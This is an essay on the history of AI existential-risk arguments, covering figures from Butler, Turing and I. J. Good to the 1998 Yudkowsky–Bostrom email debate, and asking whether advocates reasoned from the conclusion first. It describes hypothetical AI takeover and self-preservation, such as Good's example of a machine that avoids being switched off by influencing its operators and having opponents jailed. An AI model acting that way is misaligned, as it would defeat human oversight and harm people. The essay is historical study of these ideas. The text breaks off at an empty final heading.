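# Did early AI-risk advocates reach the conclusion before the arguments? The historical evidence

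## The charge and how historical records can test it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its future. Writers raised versions of the idea before anyone had built an electronic computer, but the modern debate owes a great deal to a small group of people who argued about smarter-than-human machines on internet mailing lists in the late 1990s. Two of them became especially influential. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a wide academic and business readership. By 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads had signed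 a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Most criticism of early AI-risk advocates concerns their arguments, but some critics say the advocates first believed in a coming catastrophe and then looked for reasons to expect it. This would be conclusion-first reasoning, which means holding a conclusion for other reasons and then gathering arguments for it. Whether someone did this is a biographical question. The advocates wrote a great deal, much of it in public and some of it when very young, so dated documents can partly answer it.

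### The ideas in dispute

Superintelligence is an intellect much better than the best humans in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence as machines design better machines. The Singularity is the expected point at which smarter-than-human intelligence transforms the world in ways that can't be predicted. Writers often conflate these terms. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, uses "Singularity" for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence and so set off an explosion. But a person can expect superintelligence without an explosion, and several people in this history came to expect it to arrive through decades of ordinary engineering.

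The argument for danger depends mostly on two further ideas. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not care about people. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. If both claims are true, a very intelligent machine will probably seek resources and its own continued operation, and people may be in the way. An intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct a mistake.

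Both premises have opponents. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* describes people who reject orthogonality as expecting AI to be benevolent by default, perhaps because any sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise moral truths and adopt them. People who reject instrumental convergence think most goals are harmless. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne take a middle position. They hold that an AI might seek power without destroying its competitors, as a state can, and that the exact strength of the convergence arguments is still an open question. Orthogonality matters more for the history, because someone who believes that great intelligence brings great goodness can see superintelligence as the most important development ahead without seeing any danger in it.

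### The charge

Thelot makes a cultural version of the charge, arguing that forecasts of AI doom follow an old religious pattern in which a corrupt present gives way to a time of trial and then to paradise. Thelot finds them interesting mainly as "repressed ancient anxieties". *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists motives that others allege: a psychological need for godlike figures, a wish to feel significant, alignment researchers' need for funding, and companies' desire for hype or for regulation that suits them. People who fear AI make similar allegations in return. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of inference, found that six speakers attributed complacency to denial, self-censorship or motivated thinking. It also found that two attributed existential fear to fiction and culture, and one attributed it to male status anxiety.

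None of this establishes what any particular person believed first. A forecast's resemblance to the Book of Revelation doesn't show when anyone came to believe the forecast, and a motive someone could have had may not have influenced them.

Other critics look at believers' conduct instead. Gyges (2026), in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, suggests that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any one argument. Gyges says that AI has changed enormously while the believers' opinions have not, and concludes that their position "is not actually based on the evidence". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barnett and his co-authors describe a body of theory that serves an "eschatological conclusion" (one about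 the end of the world), which its holders fit to each new fact after it emerges.

In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky himself stated the principle that gives these accusations their force. He imagined an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface are evidence about which box it is. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and box B's owner wins. The arguer writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the foot of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours box B and leaves out the rest. Each of those signs may be real, but the arguer would have written the same conclusion if the signs had been different, so the conclusion is evidence only of which owner bid higher. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes first and then writes down a probability, which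 is informative about the diamond because it depends on the signs.

Suppose an early advocate came to expect catastrophe because of temperament, reading science fiction, or a wish to matter, and only then produced arguments such as orthogonality and instrumental convergence. By Yudkowsky's criterion, those arguments, however ingenious, would not make the conclusion more likely to be true. This is the strongest form of the charge, and it is especially awkward when aimed at Yudkowsky, since he wrote the essay that sets out the criterion.

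It also has limits, some of which he stated himself. He meant the essay as a caution about one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss any unwelcome view. Even if the world's cleverest arguer says that the sun is shining, it is probably still daytime. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that a convincing case for a false claim is hard to build, so a convincing case counts for a little even when the arguer had settled the answer beforehand.

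*Against the Bottom Line* questions the parable's account of how people think. People commonly reach a conclusion by intuition, look for reasoning that would support it, and then test that reasoning. On this account, the reasoning goes wrong during the testing, when people stop checking too soon or fix flaws in the arguments for their favoured view but not in those for its rivals. That seems right, and it narrows the charge. Besides showing that the conclusion came before the arguments, a critic has to show that advocates would have kept it whatever their checking turned up.

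In the first comment under *The Bottom Line*, the economist Robin Hanson asked what would count as evidence that an author wrote the conclusion first. He noted that newspapers and academic journals do little to provide such evidence. Yudkowsky agreed that readers of other people's arguments need to know about biased selection, but said his main point was about what to infer from one's own conclusions. Unusually, the early AI-risk advocates have a long paper trail that can be used to examine Hanson's question.

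### What someone might have believed first

"AI doom" covers several beliefs, and a person can reach them years apart and by different routes. The weak claim is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. The strong claim is that it will probably cause one unless something changes. The importance claim is that creating smarter-than-human intelligence is the most important event ahead, whether it turns out well or badly.

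People in this debate constantly slide between the first two. When Gyges's essay *Against Doom and Pause AI* appeared on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Yudkowsky started, one commenter objected that most believers think doom is likely, not inevitable. Another answered that someone who argues against certain extinction need not also refute possible extinction. *Varieties of Doom* describes the same shift within a single person, who stops believing in one layer of feared outcomes and moves the anxiety back to the layer before it. A comment on *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista* distinguishes the claim that doom is likely from the claim that it is likely if development continues by present methods. The strong claim is closer to the conditional version because it includes "unless something changes".

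Critics attack the importance claim less often, though AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) comes close. It objects that the speculative assumption that human-level or greater machine intelligence will exist comes to be treated as a given and then constrains every policy choice. Optimists and pessimists in the early circle shared that assumption.

Yudkowsky's case shows why the separation matters. According to Sigal Samuel's Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, he started out wanting to speed up the creation of superintelligence and has since put the odds that it would kill everyone at 99.5 per cent. If that account of his start is accurate, he cannot have begun with the strong claim and then looked for support. But the same history counts against him on the importance claim. He believed that superintelligence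 would decide humanity's future before he became alarmed about it, and he kept that belief afterwards. Samuel quotes him as still thinking that humanity has nothing else to bet on if it is to colonise the galaxies. If he reached either conclusion before the arguments, it was more likely this one, although holding a belief early does not by itself show that he lacked reasons for it.

### Four signs

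The clearest evidence is the order of a person's dated statements. Someone who started from the conclusion should express alarm before giving any reasons for it, then add reasons one after another, all supporting the same conclusion. Someone who followed an argument should state its premises first, perhaps in texts that still reject the conclusion. But this order can mislead, because people don't always write down their reasoning as they go. A person may consider an argument for a year, announce the conclusion in one sentence and publish the reasons much later. The way arguments circulate can also mislead. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes the suggestion that a filter operates, so that only people already persuaded by the initial arguments ever hear the deeper ones. Believers would then have learned most of their arguments after they came to believe, even if an argument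 had first persuaded them.

A second kind of evidence is whether the conclusion suited the person who held it. People who start from a conclusion should tend to end up where they already wanted to be, while people who follow arguments should at least sometimes end up somewhere unwelcome. For example, a programmer who has promised supporters the fastest possible route to superintelligence might have to tell them that the route could kill everyone. But which conclusions are unwelcome can change over a career. Someone who has founded an institute to avert a danger has a financial reason to keep believing in it. Violet Hour, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an optimistic update can be the painful one, since it may imply that one's projects were less worthwhile, or one's local community less effective, than one had thought. The test should therefore be whether the conclusion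 was unwelcome when the person changed their mind. The critics have a stake in the question too. Barnett and colleagues open their essay by reporting that their opponents think the work of the critics' own company will destroy the world.

Gyges proposes testing the charge by looking at how people responded when the original argument failed. Before 2022, discussions of AI risk often centered on an intelligence explosion in which "a brain in a box in a basement" outgrows human society. Today's systems need vast amounts of computing hardware and electricity, which makes the basement version implausible. Anyone who feared doom partly for that reason should now fear it less, at least until new reasons appear. Someone who started with the conclusion would be expected to stay just as afraid and quickly find replacement arguments. Yudkowsky described how this happens in *The Genetic Fallacy*, writing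 that once an idea is in people's minds, they find support for it wherever they look. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* openly accepts the conclusion without its usual support, judging the arguments on both sides to be bad but the pessimists' conclusion likely true.

Yet a true claim can have several independent supports, and the others can still hold if one fails. Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, found that people have prioritized AI for several quite different reasons. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* reports Barnett and Erdil's view that such variety suggests motivated reasoning, whereas economists give roughly one argument against tariffs. The post replies that there is a mass of data on tariffs and not on AI. It adds that researchers who expected human-level AI a decade ago also disagreed about how it would come, with some backing games and others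 new programming languages, and shared only a rough story about growing computing power. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has also warned about changing reasons. Timing can show whether advocates already had several reasons or found new ones to save their conclusion, since a second argument already on record when the first collapsed is much less suspicious than one that appeared the following month.

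The last test is how advocates responded to contrary evidence. Someone whose belief rests on argument should revise it when the facts go against it, rather than explain the facts away. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining them away. They say the pair foresaw neither language models nor how easily people would get such models to behave in a friendly way, then maintained that their theory had allowed for both. But the two sides disagree about which facts are contrary. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot repeatedly trained to sound friendly will do so whatever its motives, so its friendly tone is little evidence of what those motives are. Barnett and colleagues answer that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is unfalsifiable in practice. Historical records can help only where someone committed to a prediction before the evidence came in.

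A change of opinion can also mislead, because new evidence may not fully explain it. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a softening of opinion among people concerned about AI, with less belief in sudden leaps and "less of a doom-y vibe". In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he doubted that new evidence was the whole explanation, because people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress more than a decade earlier. If people who change their minds also drift away from the group, the group's opinion will look fixed even though many of its members changed theirs. The test therefore has to look at individuals one at a time.

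### Which records to trust

Contemporaneous records, written at the time of the belief they express, come first because hindsight cannot have shaped them, provided that the surviving copy is the original and not a later revision. Mailing-list posts and personal web pages are often more useful than papers. One commenter under *The Bottom Line* remarked that convention requires academic papers to be dry and timeless, so authors leave out how an idea came to them. Mailing-list arguments preserve half-formed views and the objections that changed them. They also preserve bravado, so even a dated post shows what someone was willing to say to that audience, which may differ from what they believed.

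Institutional documents, such as mission statements, plans and fundraising appeals, rank next. They usually have firm dates, and they show what an organisation had committed itself to do, which is harder to fake than an opinion. But several people may have drafted them with donors in mind, so they are poor guides to how confident any one founder privately was.

Later recollections can describe reasoning that nobody wrote down at the time, but they also tend to make it neater than it was. Someone who now believes in the danger has an interest in saying they were convinced reluctantly, and someone who has left the movement may prefer to describe their earlier belief as a youthful mistake. A recollection deserves more weight when it embarrasses its author or when an older document supports it.

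Reports by other people rank last and are useful mainly as pointers to better sources. One example is Samuel's sentence about Yudkowsky's early hopes, which appeared about 25 years after the events in an article about a different subject. It includes neither the date Yudkowsky changed his mind nor his view of the risks at the time. His own pages and posts from those years can supply both.

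## Warnings before modern AI, from the nineteenth century to I. J. Good

People were predicting that machines would displace humanity about 80 years before anyone built an electronic computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* four years earlier, and Butler applied its reasoning to machinery. He argued that people were improving machines every day and giving them ever more power to regulate themselves, that this power would in time serve machines as intellect serves us, and that humans would then find themselves "the inferior race". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, lists this letter as the earliest statement that machine intelligence could threaten humanity's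 existence. Butler expected the machines to keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and to treat them kindly. But he had no doubt that machines would rule unless people destroyed them first, so the letter as written makes the strong claim that humanity faces a catastrophe, the permanent loss of control.

Butler put this strong claim into print twice, but it is not clear that he believed it. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he gave the argument to a fictional scholar whose countrymen have destroyed their advanced machines. The scholar adds that present machines' lack of consciousness is no comfort, since early forms of life lacked it too. A rival scholar answers that machines are only extra limbs. In a preface to the second edition, Butler described the chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he declined to name.

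George Eliot did something similar in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). Her narrator imagines machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves, and do everything more exactly than people because consciousness doesn't get in the way. Humans have less and less to do, so they degenerate and die out like other poorly adapted creatures. This is the strong claim again, this time ending in extinction. When a friend objects, the narrator replies that nobody really holds the premises.

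Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, was more serious. In a 1951 lecture he asked his audience to assume that thinking machines were possible. He argued that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. This comes close to the strong claim, but it depends on someone building such machines, and Turing did not say how people would fare afterwards. He was more cautious in a radio talk the same year, which supports only the weak claim. He mentioned cutting the power at strategic moments to keep machines subservient, and thought that the danger, if it came at all, would probably come within a thousand years.

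Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, had a different reason for concern. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), adapted from a lecture he gave in December 1959, he argued against the idea that a machine can never outdo its maker, since a draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it. He also warned that machines act so quickly that their operators may understand what is happening too late to intervene, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. He gave the example of a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of the country's survival. This is the weak claim, because Wiener was describing a danger to guard against.

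These warnings were not independent discoveries, because Turing cited Butler, and I. J. Good, the next major figure, had worked under Turing. But the reasons for them differed. Butler and Eliot relied on evolution, Turing on how quickly machines could learn, and Wiener on the difficulty of specifying a purpose.

### Barnett's nineteenth-century argument

Eliot's chapter entered the present dispute in 2025, when a reader remarked on how well it had anticipated modern fears of AI. Matthew Barnett, one of the founders of Mechanize, thought this was a problem for people who hold those fears. He inferred that if the core reasons for expecting doom were available in the nineteenth century, technical facts about deep learning (the training of large neural networks, the method used to build today's AI) can't be what mainly persuades people. Their belief must depend on something more abstract. One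 possibility he suggested was a conviction that biological life is good by default and artificial life is bad or dangerous. He said people were wrong to debate technical arguments as if the disagreement depended on them, though he did not say those arguments were irrelevant.

One respondent compared this to saying that the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane could not have rested on technical details, because Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics. An early hypothesis gives people something to test, and later evidence can raise or lower its probability. The respondent thought that nineteenth-century reasoning could justify putting the risk above 5 per cent but not above 50, and that facts about machine learning could then settle whether it was above or below 50. Language models had made the respondent somewhat more optimistic, while the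 newer practice of training AI on long tasks had made them somewhat less so. The respondent also applied the same inference to optimists. Plenty of Victorians presumably thought that machines would always be obedient tools, but this doesn't show that today's optimists are relying on the same intuition.

Others thought it was enough to argue that building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous. One person doubted that the details of current systems would add much. In that person's view, studying them to learn whether a future superintelligence will care about people would be like studying beetle neurons to learn whether a modern government will. Another respondent rejected the suggestion about artificial life, because biological aliens with superior intelligence would alarm the same people for much the same reasons.

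Barnett answered that all this supports only the weak claim, which he had never disputed. By "doom" he meant that catastrophe is more likely than not, and that needs much stronger evidence. In his example, if abstract reasoning supports a 5 per cent chance of doom and experience of deep learning raises it to 95 per cent, then deep learning is the main source of the concern, which it would not be for someone already at 95 per cent on abstract grounds alone. Moving from 5 per cent (odds of 1 to 19) to 95 per cent (19 to 1) would require the combined evidence from deep learning to have a likelihood ratio of 361, meaning that the evidence is 361 times more probable if the hypothesis of doom is true than if it is false. Even reaching 50 per cent would take a ratio of 19.

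Garrett Baker, another participant, proposed a way around this. A person may have thought all along that AI would probably be disastrous if it came soon, and then learned from rising test scores that it was coming soon. The technical evidence would then change their estimate of the date but not their reasons for fear. Barnett replied that it was always reasonable to expect such AI eventually, so learning that it is near justifies more pessimism only if the method now in use is riskier than what slower development would have produced. This reply seems to overlook that an early arrival also leaves less time to prepare, whatever the method.

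Barnett's argument does establish that refuting a claim about neural networks shouldn't be expected to do much to change the minds of people who were nearly certain of doom on abstract grounds, and that they shouldn't present such claims as the basis of their belief. He dated Yudkowsky's arguments for a high probability of catastrophe to around the emergence of deep learning. But the argument doesn't establish that these people started from the conclusion, because an abstract argument can persuade someone as well as a technical one can.

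Barnett's premise is also doubtful. Butler and Eliot reached the conclusion, but their work lacks most of the reasons modern advocates give. They expected machines to win an evolutionary contest, or people to waste away. Neither argued for the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence. Nearly a century after Butler's letter, Wiener worried that a machine might efficiently pursue the wrong purpose.

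The replies successfully defend the weak claim and show that later evidence could justify moving from it to the strong one. Whether it did for a particular person depends on what evidence that person cited and when.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good was a British statistician who broke German codes with Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would soon be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided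 that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because people would already need a cooperative machine to learn how to keep it cooperative.

The paper opens with a much more hopeful sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good came closest to explaining this claim a few pages later, when he estimated what the machine would be worth. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at at least 100,000 million pounds, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". His reason was that it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. It might also solve problems created by "microbes and men", as well as the social problems that the machine itself would cause.

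In the same passage, though, he wrote that the sign of this value was uncertain and that the human race might become redundant. Calling the value enormous but its sign uncertain comes very close to stating the importance claim. Good also held the weak claim, but in 1965 he was closer to the opposite of the strong claim, because he thought humanity would be in danger without the machine.

Good's technical guesses were surprisingly close to what happened later. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and to be fluent in ordinary language. But his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on these guesses, because it would apply to any machine that could design better machines. This fits Barnett's observation that the central reasoning is abstract, although Good was also paying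 close attention to the technology.

Good had warned of the dangers before his 1965 paper. In December 1958 he lectured at IBM on the Perceptron, an early neural network, and IBM printed the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it he described machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurred. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving people. He also feared a very short transition, because a mechanical brain might be of little use until it was near some critical size, and then there would suddenly be a great many excellent ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

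Good (1962) was more cheerful in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at much greater expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of the baby Newton. People could educate this last machine and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. He thought the machines would need to be properly "motivated", and he eventually wanted only one, under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines. But even if America and Russia each built one, he thought the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

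Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), which proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He also considered the suggestion that people could switch such a machine off. In a passage lukeprog reproduces, Good pointed out that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians. He also discussed a world in which machines had taken over and humans had become extinct, which he thought would be pointless if the machines were not conscious. Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, complained that Good had not pursued the "most disturbing consequences" of his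 idea, but that is hardly true of the 1970 paper.

Good's career may help explain why he thought that survival depended on the machine. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, he worked for British signals intelligence until 1959, for a naval research laboratory until 1962, and as a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research body, until 1964. He first gave the talks behind the 1965 paper in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis.

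The documentary filmmaker James Barrat makes more of this background in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*. He suggests that Good had seen machines help save Britain in the 1940s and hoped that a better one could save the world. This is Barrat's own inference, and one of the possible influences he lists, the assassination of President Kennedy, happened seven months after Good had finished his first draft. Barrat also reports a 1996 interview in which Good said that his interest in neural networks had prompted the paper.

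### The 1998 note

When Good received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, the organisers asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. He quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, said those were his words during the Cold War, and wrote that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

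Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. The passage is known through Barrat, who went to Virginia after Good's death in 2009 to interview his friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion for some thirty years, remembered that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, and later gave Barrat a copy of the document. Its date is fairly secure, because the IEEE Computer Society lists Good as a 1998 recipient of the award and Pendleton connected the biography with it.

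The wording is harder to confirm. A course page at Roanoke College repeats some of it, but took it from Barrat's book. Barrat is careless with some details. He places Good in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park instead of Hut 8, and dates his evaluation of the Perceptron to 1960, more than a year after the IBM lecture. But the passages Barrat copied from Good's published papers match the originals almost word for word, and the two sentences from the 1965 paper that appear in the note are accurate. There is little reason to doubt that Good wrote the note. Virginia Tech's 2005 reprint of Good's paper still opens with "survival", but this is weak evidence that he had changed his mind back, since reprints usually keep the original text.

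Barrat had thought of Good as an optimist and calls the note a U-turn. That is true of the opening sentence, but Good had been writing about possible extermination for forty years. He came to think it more likely, moving from the weak claim to something like the strong claim, although "suspects" is a cautious word and he gave no probability.

The note contains very little argument. Good seems to have reasoned that rival countries would build the machines whatever the danger, that nobody could then stop the machines from taking over, and that humanity would die out as a result. He gave no reason for the last step and supported the others only with the words "international competition". He had considered the same problem in 1962, when he expected the American and Russian machines to settle it by joining together. By 1998 he no longer trusted any such solution, even though the Cold War was over,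 and he didn't explain why.

Good's history still fits poorly with the charge of conclusion-first reasoning. He published the argument for an intelligence explosion decades before he came to expect extinction, and for much of that time he hoped the machine would save humanity. His new conclusion undercut his most famous writing on the subject, and he put it in a biographical note, where it was unlikely to persuade anyone. But the note is too short to show that an argument changed his mind. He may have worked out a careful case and never written it down, or he may have become more pessimistic about people.

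## The December 1998 debate between Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In December 1998, the same year Good wrote his pessimistic note, Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued by email about whether a superintelligent machine would treat people well. Bostrom doubted that it would do so automatically and wanted people to choose its values carefully. Yudkowsky thought that choosing its values was dangerous and immoral, and he wanted to build it as soon as possible. These messages are among the best evidence of what he believed before he became the leading advocate of alarm about AI.

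Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group that hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The Observer (1995) described the group as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who were fighting "all that doomy stuff" about finite resources. Max More, the British philosopher who led their institute, said the list began in 1991 or 1992. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Hanson and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, among its members. In December 1998 Yudkowsky was 19 and Bostrom was a 25-year-old philosophy student at the London School of Economics.

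The surviving archive pages date from November 2002, four years after the exchange. But the participants quoted one another at length, so anyone who altered a message would also have had to alter the replies that quoted it.

### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky came to the importance claim very quickly. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled borrowing a book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge from the library. When he reached a sentence about human history passing beyond our understanding, he thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published a web page called "Staring Into The Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996) announced it to the list that November, aged 17, and said it included an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

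Tim Freeman, a reader of the page, objected that the aim should be to maximise the probability of reaching the Singularity, not to reach it as early as possible. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Interim purpose*, replied that the two aims were equivalent, because civilisation would not last long enough for a slow approach. He thought that if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2035, it never would. He also wrote that "the Powers" (the list's word for superintelligent beings) would be ethical, and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow.

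Another member asked Yudkowsky how he could be so sure. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in December with an argument about goals. People pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue. A sensible mind checks these justifications, and won't cross the room if there is a tissue within reach. But the justifications end in wants that evolution or upbringing put there for no good reason. A much smarter mind would question those wants too, and would look for a goal that justified itself. Yudkowsky expected such a goal to be the same for every mind, so a superintelligence would discover the true morality and act on it. He saw a gap in this argument, because it depended on whether the discovery could override the goals that the machine's builders had given it, so he warned against giving it anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics.

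Yudkowsky also argued that something else would destroy humanity first. He feared nanotechnology, which on the list meant machines that build things atom by atom. People might fight wars with it, he thought, or self-replicating machines might consume everything on Earth ("grey goo"). In a second message from September 1998, he wrote that the only real decision left was whether humanity would reach the Singularity or die in a nuclear or nanotechnological war. He rejected the slower route of enhancing human brains because the procedures would have to start in infancy and each round would take a decade or more. He also trusted humans even less than he trusted AIs.

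By March 1999 Yudkowsky had put dates on this race, and another member quoted them in reply (den Otter (1999), in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*). His most realistic date for nanotechnological war was before 2015, and his earliest was 2003. For a "seed AI", one that redesigns itself until it becomes superintelligent, his most realistic date was 2020 and his earliest was 2006. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of "making it". On these dates the war would probably come before the AI, which explains both his pessimism and his hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) therefore set a target of 2010 for the seed AI, and preferably 2005. He didn't think these were the most likely dates, but they were probably the deadline for building it before nanotechnology arrived.

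In "Breaker of Dreams", Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms, because "simple efficiency may require it". He accepted that the whole human race might die and thought this would be bearable if humanity died giving birth to something greater. He wrote that his commitment to the Singularity was fairly unaffected by whether these outcomes had a probability of 0 or 90 per cent.

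Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round, overestimating fairly simple technology in the hands of fairly simple people and underestimating intelligence "beyond our wildest dreams". Yudkowsky (1999) replied that a Power might turn out to be benevolent, whereas grey goo would never decide not to eat anyone. He concluded that the best policy was to create an AI Power as fast as possible, "almost regardless" of the relative odds of hostility and benevolence. In January 2000 den Otter proposed assuming a 50 per cent chance that AIs would cause human extinction, and Yudkowsky (2000) answered, "That's good enough for me!"

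### The exchange of 4 to 11 December

Earlier that week Yudkowsky had posted a short argument for creating a superintelligence. He reasoned that either something is worth doing or nothing is. If nothing is, then no choice matters, so people can act as though something is. Nobody knows what is worth doing, but a superintelligence could find out and would then do it. He concluded that creating one was the right thing to do now.

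On 4 December, Bostrom (1998) answered in *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* that people do know some moral truths, for example that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a little fun. He argued that if it also matters morally that people now alive survive, it no longer follows that people should cause a Singularity whatever the consequences. He felt fairly sure that waiting a year would be right if it dramatically improved everyone's chances of survival. He still wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after thinking through what could go wrong.

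Three hours later Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he was at least 90 per cent sure that such torture is "not right", and that he wouldn't grossly violate ordinary morality to reach the Singularity. But he saw no need to plan for human survival. If protecting people was moral, he argued, the superintelligences would work that out and be bound by it. If morality didn't bind them, there would be "a REAL problem", though he saw no way to find out except by trying. He claimed not to care whether the Singularity came now or centuries later, except that every delay gave humanity more time to wipe itself out.

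Bostrom made the most important point in the exchange in his next message, which Yudkowsky's reply preserves in full. He was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are very wicked, he argued, and he saw no reason why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise what is good, but whether it would be motivated to act on that knowledge was a separate question. He therefore thought people should build strong moral drives into a superintelligence, preferably ones that placed great value on human survival, and take as many precautions as they had time for before launch.

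This is close to the orthogonality thesis but weaker, since Bostrom denied only that great intelligence guarantees good motives. He was addressing the gap Yudkowsky had noticed in 1996 between discovering the right goal and adopting it.

On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". His first, practical objection was that if the builders got the values wrong, or if two values conflicted, nobody could predict what the machine would do, and it might remove the source of the conflict. He asked Bostrom to define "human", warning that a machine told to preserve humans under too rigid a definition might keep people alive for ever, forbid them to change even to relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming. He argued that early mistakes would either cancel out or compound as the machine rewrote itself. He put the chance that imposed values would lead to paradise rather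 than extermination at about 1 per cent. Even that chance required either a ban on enhancing human intelligence or similar constraints on people's minds, and he thought the constraints on people would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

His other objection was moral. Bostrom had written that, whether or not it was moral, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to humans and let them upload their minds to computers. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of this would be as immoral as torturing children to death, and more certainly evil. He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers, and he thought that fixing its answers in advance might force it to do wrong.

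Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should first define a moral system that greatly valued their own survival and their gradual development into something more than human, and then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He thought the danger of an over-rigid definition was small, because a superintelligence would understand how people meant their moral terms, and because the system could include safeguards such as a clause letting humans overrule it democratically. Yudkowsky had asked what would happen if they got it wrong, and Bostrom admitted, with an expletive, that humanity might then be finished. Yudkowsky had also compared the Singularity to an enormous truck that nobody could divert, and Bostrom proposed getting into the driver's seat before it picked up speed.

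He also rejected the moral objection. Even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, he would still do it, "simply because we want to survive". He argued that the universe had resources to spare for a few humans who declined to upload, and that if human life turned out to have great moral value, protecting it would have been a wise insurance policy. He hoped to write a paper on controlling superintelligence over the Christmas holiday.

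### Brown and Hanson

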